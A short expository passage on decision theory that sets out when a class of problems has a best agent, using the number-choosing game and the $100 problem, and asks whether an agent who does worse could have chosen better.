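A class of problems has a best agent if every problem in it has an option that is optimal no matter who chooses it, and if an agent can know which problem it faces. One agent can then choose the optimal option in every problem. The number-choosing game fails the first condition, and so does the $100 problem, where the same action pays some people and not others.

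The two cases also differ in whether the person who does worse could have chosen better. A follower of logical decision theory who receives nothing in the $100 problem made no mistake, because they had no better option. A player who names 1 in the number-choosing game could have named a billion, and restricting attention to fair problems doesn't explain why that would have been a better choice.
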